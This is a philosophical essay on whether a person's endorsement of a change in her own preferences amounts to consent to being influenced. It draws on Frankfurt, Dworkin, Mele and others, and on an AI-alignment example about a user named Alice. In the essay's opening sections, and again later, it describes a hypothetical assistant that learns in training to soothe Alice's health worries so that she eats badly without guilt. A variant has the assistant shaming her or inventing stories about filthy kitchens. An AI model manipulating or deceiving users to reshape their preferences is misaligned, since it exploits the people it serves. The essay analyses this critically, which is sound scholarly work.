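# When a user's endorsed preference change counts as consent to being influenced

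## Wanting to change what one wants, and permitting someone to change it

To prefer something is to want it more than something else. Preferences change as people age, learn and spend time with new people, and people also try to change them on purpose. For example, a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes may go to a doctor or a hypnotist for help. Although the smoker approves of losing the craving, it does not follow that anyone may remove it by any means. Moral philosophers discuss when such influence is permissible in their work on autonomy and consent. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, also study this question because an assistant's replies can affect what its users want.

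*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to ignore those instructions and help her order fast food. Carroll and colleagues say it may be unclear whether the assistant should follow her original preference or her current one.

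Suppose, as the paper does next, that the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that during training it got better results by soothing her worries about her health than by repeatedly urging her to eat well. The assistant will then soothe her, and Alice will come to eat badly without guilt and end up really satisfied. "Final Alice", as the paper calls her, endorses the assistant's influence, though "Initial Alice" might have found the outcome horrifying and the influence manipulative. The example introduces a formal model of assistants that can change the preferences they serve, but it raises the question of permission without any mathematics.

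Published rules for assistants settle only part of this. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a later instruction overrides an earlier one of equal authority if the two conflict. Read literally, that means Alice gets the fast food, because her early instruction has the same user-level authority as the later requests she wanted it to block. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and ties it to care for people's deep interests and intentions. It also describes users as adults who can determine what is good for them, so initial Alice and current Alice could both appeal to it. Rules about the order of instructions don't cover the soothing, because Alice gave no instruction for it.

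In the original story, Alice wants help with what she eats. In a variant that is not in Carroll and colleagues' paper, she also asks the assistant on the first day to help her stop wanting the stuff. This is a request to change her, which the assistant could try to meet by finding dishes she likes better, explaining what salt does to blood pressure, dwelling on her weight until she felt ashamed, or inventing stories about filthy kitchens. Half a year later the craving is gone and Alice says she is glad, but it is still unclear how much of the assistant's influence she had permitted.

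### Wants about wants

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. *Do You Mind Violating My Will?* (Israel, 2024) gives the example of someone who says she wants to be the kind of person who wants to exercise, though she may have no urge to exercise now. She is expressing a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or to act on. AI papers often call this a meta-preference. A related concept is reflective endorsement, which means approving of a preference, or a change in one, after thinking about it. Hierarchical theories of autonomy, which Frankfurt's work inspired, hold that people govern themselves when they act on desires they endorse in roughly this way.

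Alice's original request needs no second-order preference. She might love burgers, be at ease with loving them, and still want someone to keep them from her until her health improves. When she asks to stop wanting them, she is judging the want itself. If an assistant only refuses to place an order, she still wants the burger and can complain or ring the restaurant herself. But if it succeeds in removing the want, she also loses the desire that would most likely have led her to object.

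Carroll and colleagues list this among the limits of their model. A person in the model scores the assistant's actions, so she can favour being influenced only indirectly, by giving high scores to actions that happen to influence her. She cannot score a change from one set of preferences to another, which is what Alice's added request is about.

A second-order preference may be no wiser or more lasting than the preference it is about. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) sorts preferences into layers that run from momentary wants through practical goals and matters of identity to abstract values. It places preferences about which motives should govern action among the longer-term commitments of identity. Ideally, Alice's wish belongs there, but she may equally have formed it on a bad morning and given it up by lunch.

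### A changed preference or a changed mind

Some preferences change because a person learns a fact. In *Preference Change*, a 2023 introduction to the subject, Strohmaier and Messerli imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns which ticket is the winning one, and then she strongly prefers it. She wanted to win all along. Strohmaier and Messerli call her preference for that ticket derived and her preference for winning fundamental, or basic. A preference is basic when no other preference, together with the person's beliefs, justifies it or explains why she has it.

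Alice can stop wanting burgers in either way. If she stops wanting them because she reads how much salt they contain and wants to avoid a stroke, only a derived preference has changed. If she comes to dislike the taste for its own sake, a basic preference has changed. The same distinction applies to the soothing in the original story. The assistant may have truthfully told her that her test results had improved, which was good news about an existing concern, or the concern itself may have faded.

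Strohmaier and Messerli hold that a piece of information can set off a change in a basic preference. They describe an outgoing person who receives a letter with news of a loved one's death and loses her taste for company. The news caused the change, but not by giving her a reason, because she had not valued parties as a means to something that the death made impossible.

An assistant affects Alice almost entirely by telling her things, and a true sentence can still act on her as the letter acted on its reader. A rough test is to imagine that she later learns the information was wrong. If the salt figure turns out to be a misprint and her appetite returns, the change was derived. If the correction makes no difference, something more basic has probably changed, or she has formed a habit in the meantime. This test picks out the cases in which permission matters most. An assistant ordinarily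 needs no special permission to tell an adult a relevant truth, but it may well need permission to reshape what she cares about by a route that bypasses her reasons.

Not everyone accepts that basic preferences change. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable tastes, the same for everybody, can account even for heroin addiction. The addict still wants euphoria, as he always did, but his past use has made it harder to produce. On that view, nobody could change Alice's basic preferences, and her added request would amount to asking for information or better substitutes. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a model can fit behaviour without being the most plausible account of it, and that heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences have their physical basis. That is a good reply for heroin, but it is less obvious how an assistant that only talks would change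 basic preferences, though the letter suggests that there is a way.

### Endorsement and consent

Endorsement is an attitude, so Alice can endorse a change in herself silently, years after it happened, and with nobody else in mind. Consent, by contrast, concerns another party and changes what that party may do. *The limits of consent*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, gives the example of tattooing someone, which consent turns from a serious assault into a service. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd calls this the "moral magic" of consent.

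*Consent and Normativity* reports near-universal agreement among philosophers that valid consent gives another person a permission they would otherwise lack. Philosophers agree much less about the conditions for validity, which concern matters like understanding and freedom from pressure, and about whether a person must express her consent or can give it in thought alone. Even unexpressed consent is more than a wish. Israel cites Joseph Raz's definition, on which people consent by doing something that they believe will change what others may do, and that has this effect because they do it with that belief. Alice can long for a result without believing that she has given anyone permission to bring it about.

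Suppose Alice has wished for years that she did not crave fast food, and has confided this only to her diary. Her brother reads the diary. Without telling her, he starts doctoring her takeaways so that they taste slightly foul, and within a few months the craving is gone, which pleases her. She endorsed the change before it happened and endorses it now, but she never gave her brother permission to bring it about.

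A reader of the website AskPhilosophers asked, in a question Haslanger (2008) took up there, whether knowing beyond reasonable doubt that someone wants our action is as good as having their consent. The brother's conduct suggests that it is not. Alice's wish settled which outcome she would welcome, but it was still up to her to decide whether she wanted help, from whom, and whether anybody could tamper with her dinner to bring it about. The diary gave him evidence of how she might have answered, which is a reason to ask her.

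People can also consent to something they do not endorse. The Philosophical Salon's *Consent is not a Contract* points out that most people do not want to have surgery, though many consent to it. They do usually want the cure, so a clearer example is one in which the person does not want the result either. A man who loves his evening wine might agree to take a drug that will dull his taste for it. He understands what the drug does, and he takes it as a favour to his wife, who has asked but not threatened. He thinks the change will leave him worse off and does not approve of it, but he has still given his doctor permission to make it.

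Even together, endorsement and consent do not always give full permission. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew imagines a host who offers a visitor an ornament because she always wants others to have what they want. She acquired this preference in a family that punished her whenever she sought something for herself. The preference is truly hers, and she endorses it on reflection. Pettigrew still thinks the visitor does some wrong in taking the ornament, though less than if she had never offered it. If he is right, consent can give partial permission, and a helper who has heard a sincere and considered "yes" may have less permission than they think.

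### When approval comes, and what it covers

A person can approve of a change before, during or after it. Carroll and colleagues compare several standards for judging an assistant, including the person's initial preferences, her preferences at each moment, and her final preferences. Alice's story shows how much the verdicts can differ.

If Alice approves the change beforehand, she judges it by preferences the assistant has not yet influenced, but she may have little idea what life without the craving is like. Halfway through, she knows more and can still stop, though the assistant has begun to alter the standards she judges by. Afterwards, she knows from experience what the change is like, but her approval may be one of its effects. Carroll and colleagues see the appeal of relying on her later judgment, since people often refine their wants over time, but they warn that an assistant guided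 only by her final preferences has a strong incentive to turn her into someone who approves. They also warn that an assistant guided only by her initial preferences may lock her into an outlook she later has good reason to leave.

Asking Alice more often does not solve the problem. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain, and that the wording of a question affects the preferences people express. An assistant that asks Alice every Sunday whether she likes how things are going may therefore help create the approval it records.

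Timing matters for consent in another way, because people ordinarily give permission before the act it covers. In Israel's example, Peter sincerely objects to eating animals but gives in whenever meat tempts him. He decides to train himself by going to meat festivals, and he asks his friend Mary to step in before he eats. When he reaches for a steak and she stops him, she frustrates his desire at that moment, but at his own earlier request. It seems clear that she may stop him, but it would be much less clear if Peter put down his fork and calmly told her that he had changed his mind about animals. Alice's request for fast food could be a lapse she foresaw or a reconsidered view, and she may type the same words in either case.

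Alice may approve of her new preference, of the method that produced it, or of whoever influenced her, and approving of one does not mean she approves of the others. She may be delighted to have lost her craving but appalled to learn that the assistant made up the story about the kitchen. She may accept blunt remarks about her weight from her sister but resent the same remarks from a product whose maker profits when she keeps talking to it.

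Carroll and colleagues pass quickly from Alice's satisfaction to her endorsement of the assistant's influence. But satisfaction means only that she gets what she now wants. People can be satisfied without approving of their wants, and can approve of their wants without knowing how they came to have them. The assistant soothed Alice because soothing raised its score in training, and it is hard to see how she could endorse that without knowing it. Kanwal and Tran distinguish more clearly between endorsing the result and endorsing the method. They want people to reflectively endorse how their values develop, and they list bounds on manipulation as a separate requirement, which would be redundant if endorsing the result were enough to justify the method.

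In the variant, Alice speaks before the change, addresses the assistant, and names the preference she wants to lose. She does not mention methods, so the scope of her consent (the actions, methods and outcomes it permits) is uncertain. On any reasonable reading it covers better recipes, but it almost certainly does not cover invented stories about kitchens, since she had no reason to expect her assistant to lie. Shaming her is harder to judge, because she knows that shame can work on her, did not rule it out, and might have agreed to it if the assistant had asked.

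## What it takes to endorse a preference as one's own

Alice asked her assistant to help her stop wanting fast food. To determine how far that request reaches, we first need to know whether the wish behind it was really hers or only the strongest of several wants she had that morning. All of a person's desires are hers in the sense that she has them, but she may still disown some of them. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, but sees nothing good in doing so. Philosophers of autonomy, or self-government, have tried to explain what separates an urge like that from a desire the person endorses.

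### Frankfurt's three addicts

Much of this work starts from the distinction between first-order and second-order desires in Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971; reprinted in Watson, *Free Will*, 1982). A person usually has many first-order desires at once, and most of them don't lead to action. Frankfurt uses "will" for the desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted. She may also want a particular first-order desire to be her will. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, and he thinks a being that has no such volitions is not a person.

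Frankfurt separates second-order volitions from other second-order desires because someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. For example, a doctor who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to have the craving. But he doesn't want to take the drug, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he couldn't. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. A man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to determine what he does has a second-order volition, and he must already have the desire to concentrate.

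Alice's request in the variant goes further than a volition, because she wants to stop craving burgers as well as to act on her concern for her health. If she only wanted to act on that concern, she would have what she wanted on any evening when she craved a burger but cooked lentils.

Frankfurt then imagines three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always fails. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should determine what he does. He identifies with that desire, and withdraws from the desire to take the drug, by forming this volition. He can therefore meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug, even though that force is his own craving.

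The wanton addict has no second-order volitions. He may be clever about getting the drug, and he may have a competing urge to abstain, but he does not care which urge he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt says the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But he takes the drug freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made that will his own by wanting to be moved by the craving.

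On these terms, the Alice whom the assistant soothed into eating badly without guilt resembles the willing addict if she has considered her appetite and is glad that it moves her. If she has simply stopped thinking about it, she is satisfied in the way a wanton can be, and the assistant's developers have no endorsement to cite.

Frankfurt allows in a footnote that a person may form a second-order volition capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake, and that it need not express a moral view. The volition is an evaluation only in the sense that it is a preference. Reflective endorsement therefore demands more than Frankfurt required in 1971.

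The philosopher Gerald Dworkin developed a similar theory in the 1970s, but his was explicitly about autonomy, whereas Frankfurt had been writing about free will. Christman's 1988 survey, *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, treats the two theories as a single model and quotes Dworkin's 1981 formula: a person is autonomous if she identifies with her desires, goals and values, and if nothing has influenced that identification in a way that makes it alien to her. Dworkin calls the second condition procedural independence. It concerns where an endorsement came from, and Frankfurt has no such condition. Dworkin also asks whether a person approves of having a desire, whereas Frankfurt asks whether she wants it to move her. Finally, Dworkin regards autonomy as a feature of whole persons or whole lives, so it makes little sense on his view to ask whether a single desire is autonomous.

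Christman finds the word "identify" ambiguous. It may mean only that a person acknowledges a desire as part of her, but she can do that even with a craving she feels stuck with. If it means that she approves of the desire, then no desire she disapproves of can be autonomous, and she could be fully self-governing only if she saw herself as perfect. But most people would say that if a man knows he is lazy and mildly regrets it, his laziness is still his own.

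### The authority of the higher desire

If a desire becomes mine because I have a further desire about it, someone can ask what makes the further desire mine. A third-order desire might do it, but the same question arises about that desire and every one above it. Frankfurt remarked that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming ever-higher desires, but he argued that the stopping point need not be arbitrary. When someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, he wrote, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. A man who wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to work has already decided that there are no further questions to ask about that volition.

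Watson thought the appeal to a decisive commitment was either weak or self-defeating. Second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing desire, with no special status. A person might be a wanton about her second-order desires, and not care which of them wins. If a decisive commitment means only that she refuses to go on to higher-order desires, the refusal is arbitrary. If it means more, then the desire is hers because of the commitment and not because of its place in the hierarchy.

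Christman reports that Irving Thalberg pressed a slightly different form of the regress against Dworkin. If an act of identification must itself be autonomous, it needs another act behind it, and so on. Dropping the requirement at some level means accepting that autonomous desires can rest on an endorsement that is not autonomous. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) sorts the defenders of hierarchy by how they respond. Frankfurt and Michael Bratman respond structurally, by looking for something in the person's attitudes that ends the series. Dworkin, Christman and Alfred Mele respond procedurally, by looking at how she arrived at those attitudes.

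In his later paper "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), Frankfurt calls an endorsement decisive if the person makes it without reservation, believing that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind. This is roughly like checking a sum. People could always add the column again, but stopping isn't arbitrary once they are confident of the total. Christman worries about where endorsements come from, and objects that a hypnotist could produce the same confidence.

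Frankfurt later explained identification in terms of satisfaction. In the version that *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) sets out, a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire, meaning she has no still higher aversion to it. Such a person is wholehearted. Because satisfaction is the absence of resistance, it needs no further attitude to back it up, so the regress never starts. This is neater than the 1971 reply, but a person may also feel no resistance because she is depressed or worn out. If Alice has stopped minding her cravings because she is too tired to mind anything, she is satisfied in Frankfurt's sense, but few people would say that she endorses them.

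Watson's own proposal does without the hierarchy. He distinguishes desiring something from valuing it. A person's values are the aims and principles she would say make up a good and defensible life, if she were calm and not deceiving herself. She combines these with her factual beliefs to judge what is best to do. She acts unfreely when something else, such as appetite or a habit from her upbringing, moves her against those judgments. Watson also thinks Frankfurt has the order wrong. People mostly ask what is worth doing, and only rarely which of their desires they want to act on. Alice first judges that her health matters more than burgers, and that judgment gives her a reason to form the second-order desire not to act on her craving.

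This gives the wish some authority, since it rests on what she takes to be good. Watson can also explain why a person's values count as her own. She can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, and if she disowned them all, she would have no standpoint from which to act. But judgments about what is good leave many choices open. A person may think a life of study and a life of public service are equally worthwhile, commit herself to one, and from then on treat its demands, but not the other's, as her own.

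Bratman's view fits that case better. In papers such as "A Desire of One's Own" (2003), he appeals to long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons when deciding what to do. Alice might have a policy of giving cravings no weight when she chooses dinner. Such a policy is a settled intention, and it connects what she does this week with what she does next spring. On a view of persons that goes back to John Locke, such connections help make her the same agent over time. Bratman therefore answers Watson's question about authority by saying that the policy represents where Alice stands because it organises her life, which it would do whatever order of desire it belonged to. He also keeps a version of Frankfurt's satisfaction, since the policy must not conflict with her other policies of the same kind.

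Persistence can be a fault, though. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues discuss Pat, a 70-year-old grandfather. As a young man, Pat came to believe, without improper influence, that children flourish only if their parents are married. His son's children are flourishing in a stable home with unmarried parents, yet Pat cannot bring himself to reconsider. His attitudes are consistent, and he has held them for half a century. Niker and colleagues conclude that he is not autonomous in this conviction because experience no longer affects it. If they are right, a policy needs to be open to revision as well as lasting, which makes it harder to say how much of a person's authority over herself comes from the policy's persistence.

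The objections so far don't settle whether a person should change her desires or her view of them when the two conflict. Marilyn Friedman's *Autonomy and the Split-Level Self* (1986) challenges the assumption that she should keep the higher attitude, her view of her desires. Christman, reporting Friedman's argument, gives the example of a woman whose upbringing has taught her that keeping house for others is her duty. She hates washing the dishes but makes herself do them on principle. On a hierarchical theory, the principle is what she really stands for and the hatred is an obstacle. But it seems at least as likely that the hatred is the better sign of who she is, and that she ought to revise the principle.

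*It's Easy Being Free* raises a similar doubt about an agent who could, with enough therapy, bring the desires she acts on into line with her second-order volitions, but who could also end the conflict by changing those volitions. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) notes that people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives, and that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Alice's wish to be rid of her craving for burgers might come from a faint embarrassment she picked up from colleagues, while the burgers might be part of Friday evenings with her oldest friends. An assistant that always sided with the second-order preference would then favour that embarrassment over her stronger desire.

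A defender of the hierarchical theory can reply that it was only meant to identify which desires a person endorses, and that people sometimes endorse the wrong ones. The housewife holds her principle, and it would be presumptuous to tell her that her real self is the part that hates dishes. This reply is fair, but if an endorsement may be mistaken, it is weaker evidence of what would be good for the person and a weaker reason to help her reshape the desires she rejects.

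### At what time must a person endorse a preference?

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that a person's endorsement of a preference must depend at least partly on her preferences, which change over her lifetime. So we also need to specify when she must endorse a preference for it to count as autonomous. Pettigrew calls this the problem of the fractured self.

Endorsing a preference while one has it may not be enough to make it one's own. Pettigrew objects that if it were enough, the addict would count as autonomous, which some philosophers wish to deny. The objection doesn't apply to every addict, because Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects his craving even while he gives in to it. It does apply to people whose approval comes and goes with the craving. Watson describes desires that affect a person's judgment, so that she thinks the object worth pursuing only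 while she wants it, and regrets it before and after.

Pettigrew's example of temptation has the same structure. At 1.00 he prefers five minutes on social media to none, and none to half an hour. Once he has logged on, he prefers half an hour to five minutes, and five minutes to none. By 1.31 he has logged off and his first ranking has returned. If his view of his own preferences changes with them, then at 1.05 he endorses wanting to stay, and by this test that preference is as much his own as any other he has.

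Requiring a person to endorse a preference before acquiring it deals with temptation, because a person about to be tempted does not endorse the preference he is about to acquire. But the requirement goes wrong when a change is deep and lasting. Pettigrew imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. He now spends his free time with close friends and at an evening club for disabled adults, and he prefers that life to a parent's. He knows that if he adopted, he would come to love the child and prefer being a parent, but he does not now endorse that later preference. If endorsement has to come first, his devotion to the child could never be his own, even after he had endorsed it for twenty years.

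Judging endorsement at a later date gives more plausible results for adoption and the half-hour online, but it makes whether a preference is someone's own depend on events that have not happened yet. Suppose a woman converts to a religion at thirty and loses her faith at fifty. On this view, her piety at forty was never her own, though it would have been if she had died at forty-nine. Later approval may also be a product of the change itself. The "as judged by themselves" test that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed for nudges has the same weakness. Requiring endorsement at every date avoids favouring one period over another, but only people whose values never changed much would meet that requirement.

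It is easier to side against the half-hour online because the episode is short and the person's earlier outlook returns afterwards, so he can judge it from both before and after. A rule that relied on a person's calm judgment outside an episode would handle that case, and probably most of Alice's lapses. It would not settle the case of adoption, because the man would be calm whether or not he had adopted, but his judgment would differ.

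Edna Ullmann-Margalit's paper "Big Decisions" (2006) deals with choices of this size. As Pettigrew reports her proposal, someone whose first-order preferences are about to change should ask which of the two sets he would prefer to have. But this second-order preference often changes too. Before adopting a child, he prefers his child-free preferences to a parent's, and afterwards he prefers the parent's. He then has to choose between two second-order rankings, and appealing to a third order wouldn't help if his preferences changed there as well.

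The proposal does work when the second-order preference stays the same. In the variant, Alice wants to lose her craving while she still has it, and she still prefers to be without it once it is gone. Her first-order preference has changed, but initial and final Alice agree about which appetite is better to have. In the original story, the soothing changed both preferences. Initial Alice wanted to go on caring about her diet and final Alice is content not to, so asking each of them which preferences she would prefer to have only restates the disagreement.

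For decisions such as adoption, Pettigrew favours treating a person as a series of selves and taking a weighted average of how they value each outcome. Suppose the man scores staying child-free at 7 now and would still do so later if he never adopted. He scores adopting at 4 now but would score it at 12 as a parent. If his present and later selves have equal weight, adopting averages 8 and beats staying child-free, but its average falls to 6 if his present self has three-quarters of the weight. The answer depends on the weights, and Pettigrew leaves open what they should be. He offers the method as a theory of rational choice and does not claim that it shows which preferences are a person's own.

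Thinking in terms of successive selves also raises what Pettigrew calls the problem of the unit of autonomy: whether it is the whole person who is autonomous, as Dworkin thought, or each self in turn. Saying that a self is autonomous at a time and a person over a life doesn't resolve this, because a self may last for years and the two kinds of autonomy can conflict, as when someone binds her future self. If selves are the unit, final Alice's contentment determines which preferences are hers now, and initial Alice has no more say than a stranger. If the whole person is the unit, initial Alice's horror still matters, though nobody has shown how much. Pettigrew offers no solution to either problem.

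### Owning a preference and permitting an act

Suppose Alice is wholehearted about her wish to lose her craving, the wish follows from what she values, she has made it her policy, and she holds to it before, during and after the change. The wish then passes all these tests and is as fully hers as a wish can be. Dismissing it as a passing mood would be a mistake, and anyone wondering how to help her would have good reason to take it seriously.

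As with the wish a brother reads in his sister's diary, endorsing a preference gives nobody else permission. Christman distinguishes autonomy as a psychological condition, the ability to examine and govern one's own desires, from autonomy as a right against certain kinds of treatment. Someone can violate the right and leave the condition intact. In his example, parents keep choosing their adolescent daughter's clothes, car and home, buying everything in secret as a surprise. They do not stop her from examining her tastes or identifying with them. But even if she endorsed every one of those tastes and her parents matched them perfectly, they would still have treated her as if she could not choose for herself.

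Frankfurt makes a related point in a footnote about the willing addict. Suppose someone else deliberately made him an addict. Frankfurt thinks both may then be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people are each fully responsible for turning on a light if they flick separate switches at the same moment and either switch would have been enough. The addict's endorsement makes the craving his own, but the other person is still responsible for what he did. Treating the endorsement as permission would require a further argument connecting the addict's attitude towards his own desire with what someone else may do to him.

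## Why the origin of an endorsement matters

Alfred Mele devised a case in which someone gives a person new values and also makes her approve of them. Cyr's *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* retells it. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. She has refined those values over years of careful reflection and thinks long days in the office would ruin a life she enjoys. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either of them, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, then brainwashers to give Beth the same ranking of values and erase any that compete with it. Soon Beth is staying late to review a manuscript for a journal, which she would not have done before.

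Beth now wants to work all hours, and she approves of wanting it. Frankfurt would ask whether she is satisfied with her second-order desire, and she is, just as Ann is. Watson would ask whether the desire follows from what she values, and it does. Bratman would look for a settled policy of treating the desire as a reason, which the brainwashers could have copied from Ann along with her other attitudes. These questions all concern a person's present attitudes, and Ann and Beth have the same ones about work. An account based only on present attitudes must therefore give the same answer for both women. Yet most people would say that Beth's devotion, unlike Ann's, is the dean's doing rather than her own.

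A defender of such accounts might argue that Beth has lost some ability. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, attributes this strategy to David Shoemaker, who suggests that implanted attitudes are not a person's own because she cannot reflect on them critically and alter them. Weimer replies that a competent brainwasher can leave her capacity for reflection intact and make the new values so central to her outlook that she uses them to judge everything else and seldom questions them. Beth may still ask herself whether she spends too long at lunch, but she will answer as Ann would. People with ordinary histories treat their deepest values in much the same way, so this can't be what distinguishes Beth from Ann.

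Mele and Cyr mostly discuss whether Beth is morally responsible for what she does. The dean had no permission to change her when he began, because he never asked. It is harder to say how much authority her endorsement has afterwards. Suppose he offers her a second treatment that would remove her remaining interest in holidays, and she gladly agrees. She understands the offer and nobody has threatened her. If her endorsement has full authority, the dean can use the first treatment to make her someone who will permit the second.

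### Three conditions on a preference's history

Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence is meant to exclude cases like Beth's. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) quotes his later explanation that spelling out this condition requires distinguishing influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that promote and improve them. Hypnotic suggestion, "manipulative coercive persuasion" and subliminal influence subvert these faculties. The condition puts no limit on what a person may value, provided she accepts it on her own. Dworkin wanted a principled way to draw the distinction but admitted that he had no general account of it. His condition separates the dean's brainwashers from a teacher who makes philosophy exciting, but it gives little help with an assistant that makes Alice ashamed of her weight.

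Christman proposed a more definite test in 1991. As Weimer reports it, an attitude is autonomous if the person approved, or would have approved, of how it developed, and if her approval did not result from a lack of rationality or self-awareness. Christman later replaced approval with the absence of alienation. In the 2007 version, a person imagines reflecting critically and at length on the attitude, given an adequate description of how she came to have it. The attitude can be autonomous only if she would not then feel alienated from it. This demands less than approval, so a man who mildly regrets his laziness might still pass.

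Weimer objects that the person's answer depends on her present psychology, which brings back the problem of Ann and Beth. If Beth learns what the dean did, she will probably be appalled and feel alienated from her new values, provided the brainwashers left her old dislike of interference intact. If they removed that dislike too, she may see the treatment as a lucky break. On the 2007 test, then, her devotion to work is more likely to count as her own if the brainwashers were more thorough, which seems backwards.

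Mele's condition, from his 1995 book *Autonomous Agents*, concerns the process itself. In his special sense of the word, a person is compelled to have an attitude, and so does not have it autonomously, if all of the following are true:

- She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the ability to assess and revise her values rationally.
- As a result, she is practically unable to shed it. Her own psychology keeps her from creating the conditions in which she could give it up, and those conditions will not arise without her.
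- She did not perform or arrange the bypassing herself.
- She neither has nor used to have other attitudes that would support her identifying with it, apart from any that she cannot shed and that she got through bypassing she did not ask for.

Beth is compelled in this sense if she can no longer shake off her new values. The last clause rules out the objection that she now has plenty of attitudes in favour of hard work, since the brainwashers supplied those too. If Beth had always half wished she could work like Ann, Mele would not count her as compelled, because her own earlier attitudes would support her new values. But the dean would have had no more permission to change her values than the brother had to read his sister's diary.

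Bypassing a person's capacities for control is not enough by itself to make the resulting attitude alien to her. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, notes that many everyday influences probably bypass these capacities, and he retells Mele's example of Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give Carl a resistible urge to eat a snack, and Carl gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility for eating the snack depends on whether the urge came from the manipulator or arose in the normal way. That seems right, but the manipulator still should not have flashed the messages. A lot of influence requires a person's permission even though it leaves her values her own and leaves her responsible for her actions.

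### The reply that history is irrelevant

Frankfurt rejected historical conditions on responsibility. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) quotes him as saying that if someone is wholeheartedly behind the desire he acts on, then as far as his responsibility goes "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added only that the person's attitudes must fit reasonably well with the rest of his psychology. On this view, Beth is as responsible for her late nights as Ann is for hers.

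The best support for Frankfurt is that nobody chooses where to start. Cyr points out that when children first become responsible for anything, they act from characters that are entirely a matter of luck. If they can still be responsible, he sees no relevant difference that would excuse Beth. But Ann had more control over becoming the person she is, so Cyr thinks Beth is responsible to a lesser degree. He says the same of a wicked man who does a good deed after a sudden religious conversion gives him better values. Such people can become more responsible as they reflect on their new values and reshape them.

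Mele doubts that later interference is irrelevant just because a person's early character is a matter of luck. He imagines Mickey, a kind little boy who is about to become responsible for what he does. Overnight, manipulators give him the values of a little rascal, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him, even though he had done little to form his earlier character. He had learned something from the results of his behaviour, and without the manipulators he would hardly have acted as he did.

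Frankfurt was writing about responsibility, and someone could agree with him about Beth's late nights while denying that her "yes" permits a second treatment. Cyr's idea of degrees is more useful here. If Beth learns what happened and spends ten years examining her life, her agreement to further changes would presumably count for more than it did the morning after the brainwashing. On this view, an endorsement's history affects how much weight it has, and that effect can fade, but only if Beth gets the facts and time she needs.

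Agents who have no history pose a further difficulty for historical conditions. Mele's example is Athena, who "magically comes into existence" with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and the ability to shed any of them. She has never done anything, so she cannot have shaped her values. Mele does not know whether she is possible. On Donald Davidson's view, she would have no thoughts at all because of the way she came to exist. But if she is possible, Mele sees no reason why her values could not be her own, and in that case having helped to form one's values cannot be a general requirement for owning them.

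Mele therefore prefers a negative requirement, that a person lack a certain kind of history. In his 2019 version, people are not responsible for an action if manipulators, without their consent, suddenly and radically changed long-standing values for which they were responsible and which had ruled out even a desire to act that way. The change must also leave them either unable to bring themselves to do anything else, or able to do so only because of other implanted values that are radically unlike their old ones. The formula does not apply to Athena because nobody replaced her values. If that is the difference between her and Beth, then much of what is wrong in Beth's case is that the brainwashers erased values she had worked out for herself. This explanation is plausible for adults, but it offers little protection to people whose values someone else shapes before they have any settled ones.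 Mele grants that his formula does not cover Mickey, though he still thinks it matters how Mickey got his new values.

### Sour grapes and deliberate change

A person's endorsement can have a doubtful origin even when nobody else brought it about. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which adjust to the options a person has, usually without the person noticing. He contrasted them with preferences that come from character planning, in which someone knows what is out of reach and deliberately changes what she wants. If two runners' knees give out, one might adapt by coming to believe that he never liked running, while the other might be sorry to stop and set out to learn to love swimming. Elster thought adaptation threatened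 people's autonomy in a way that planning did not.

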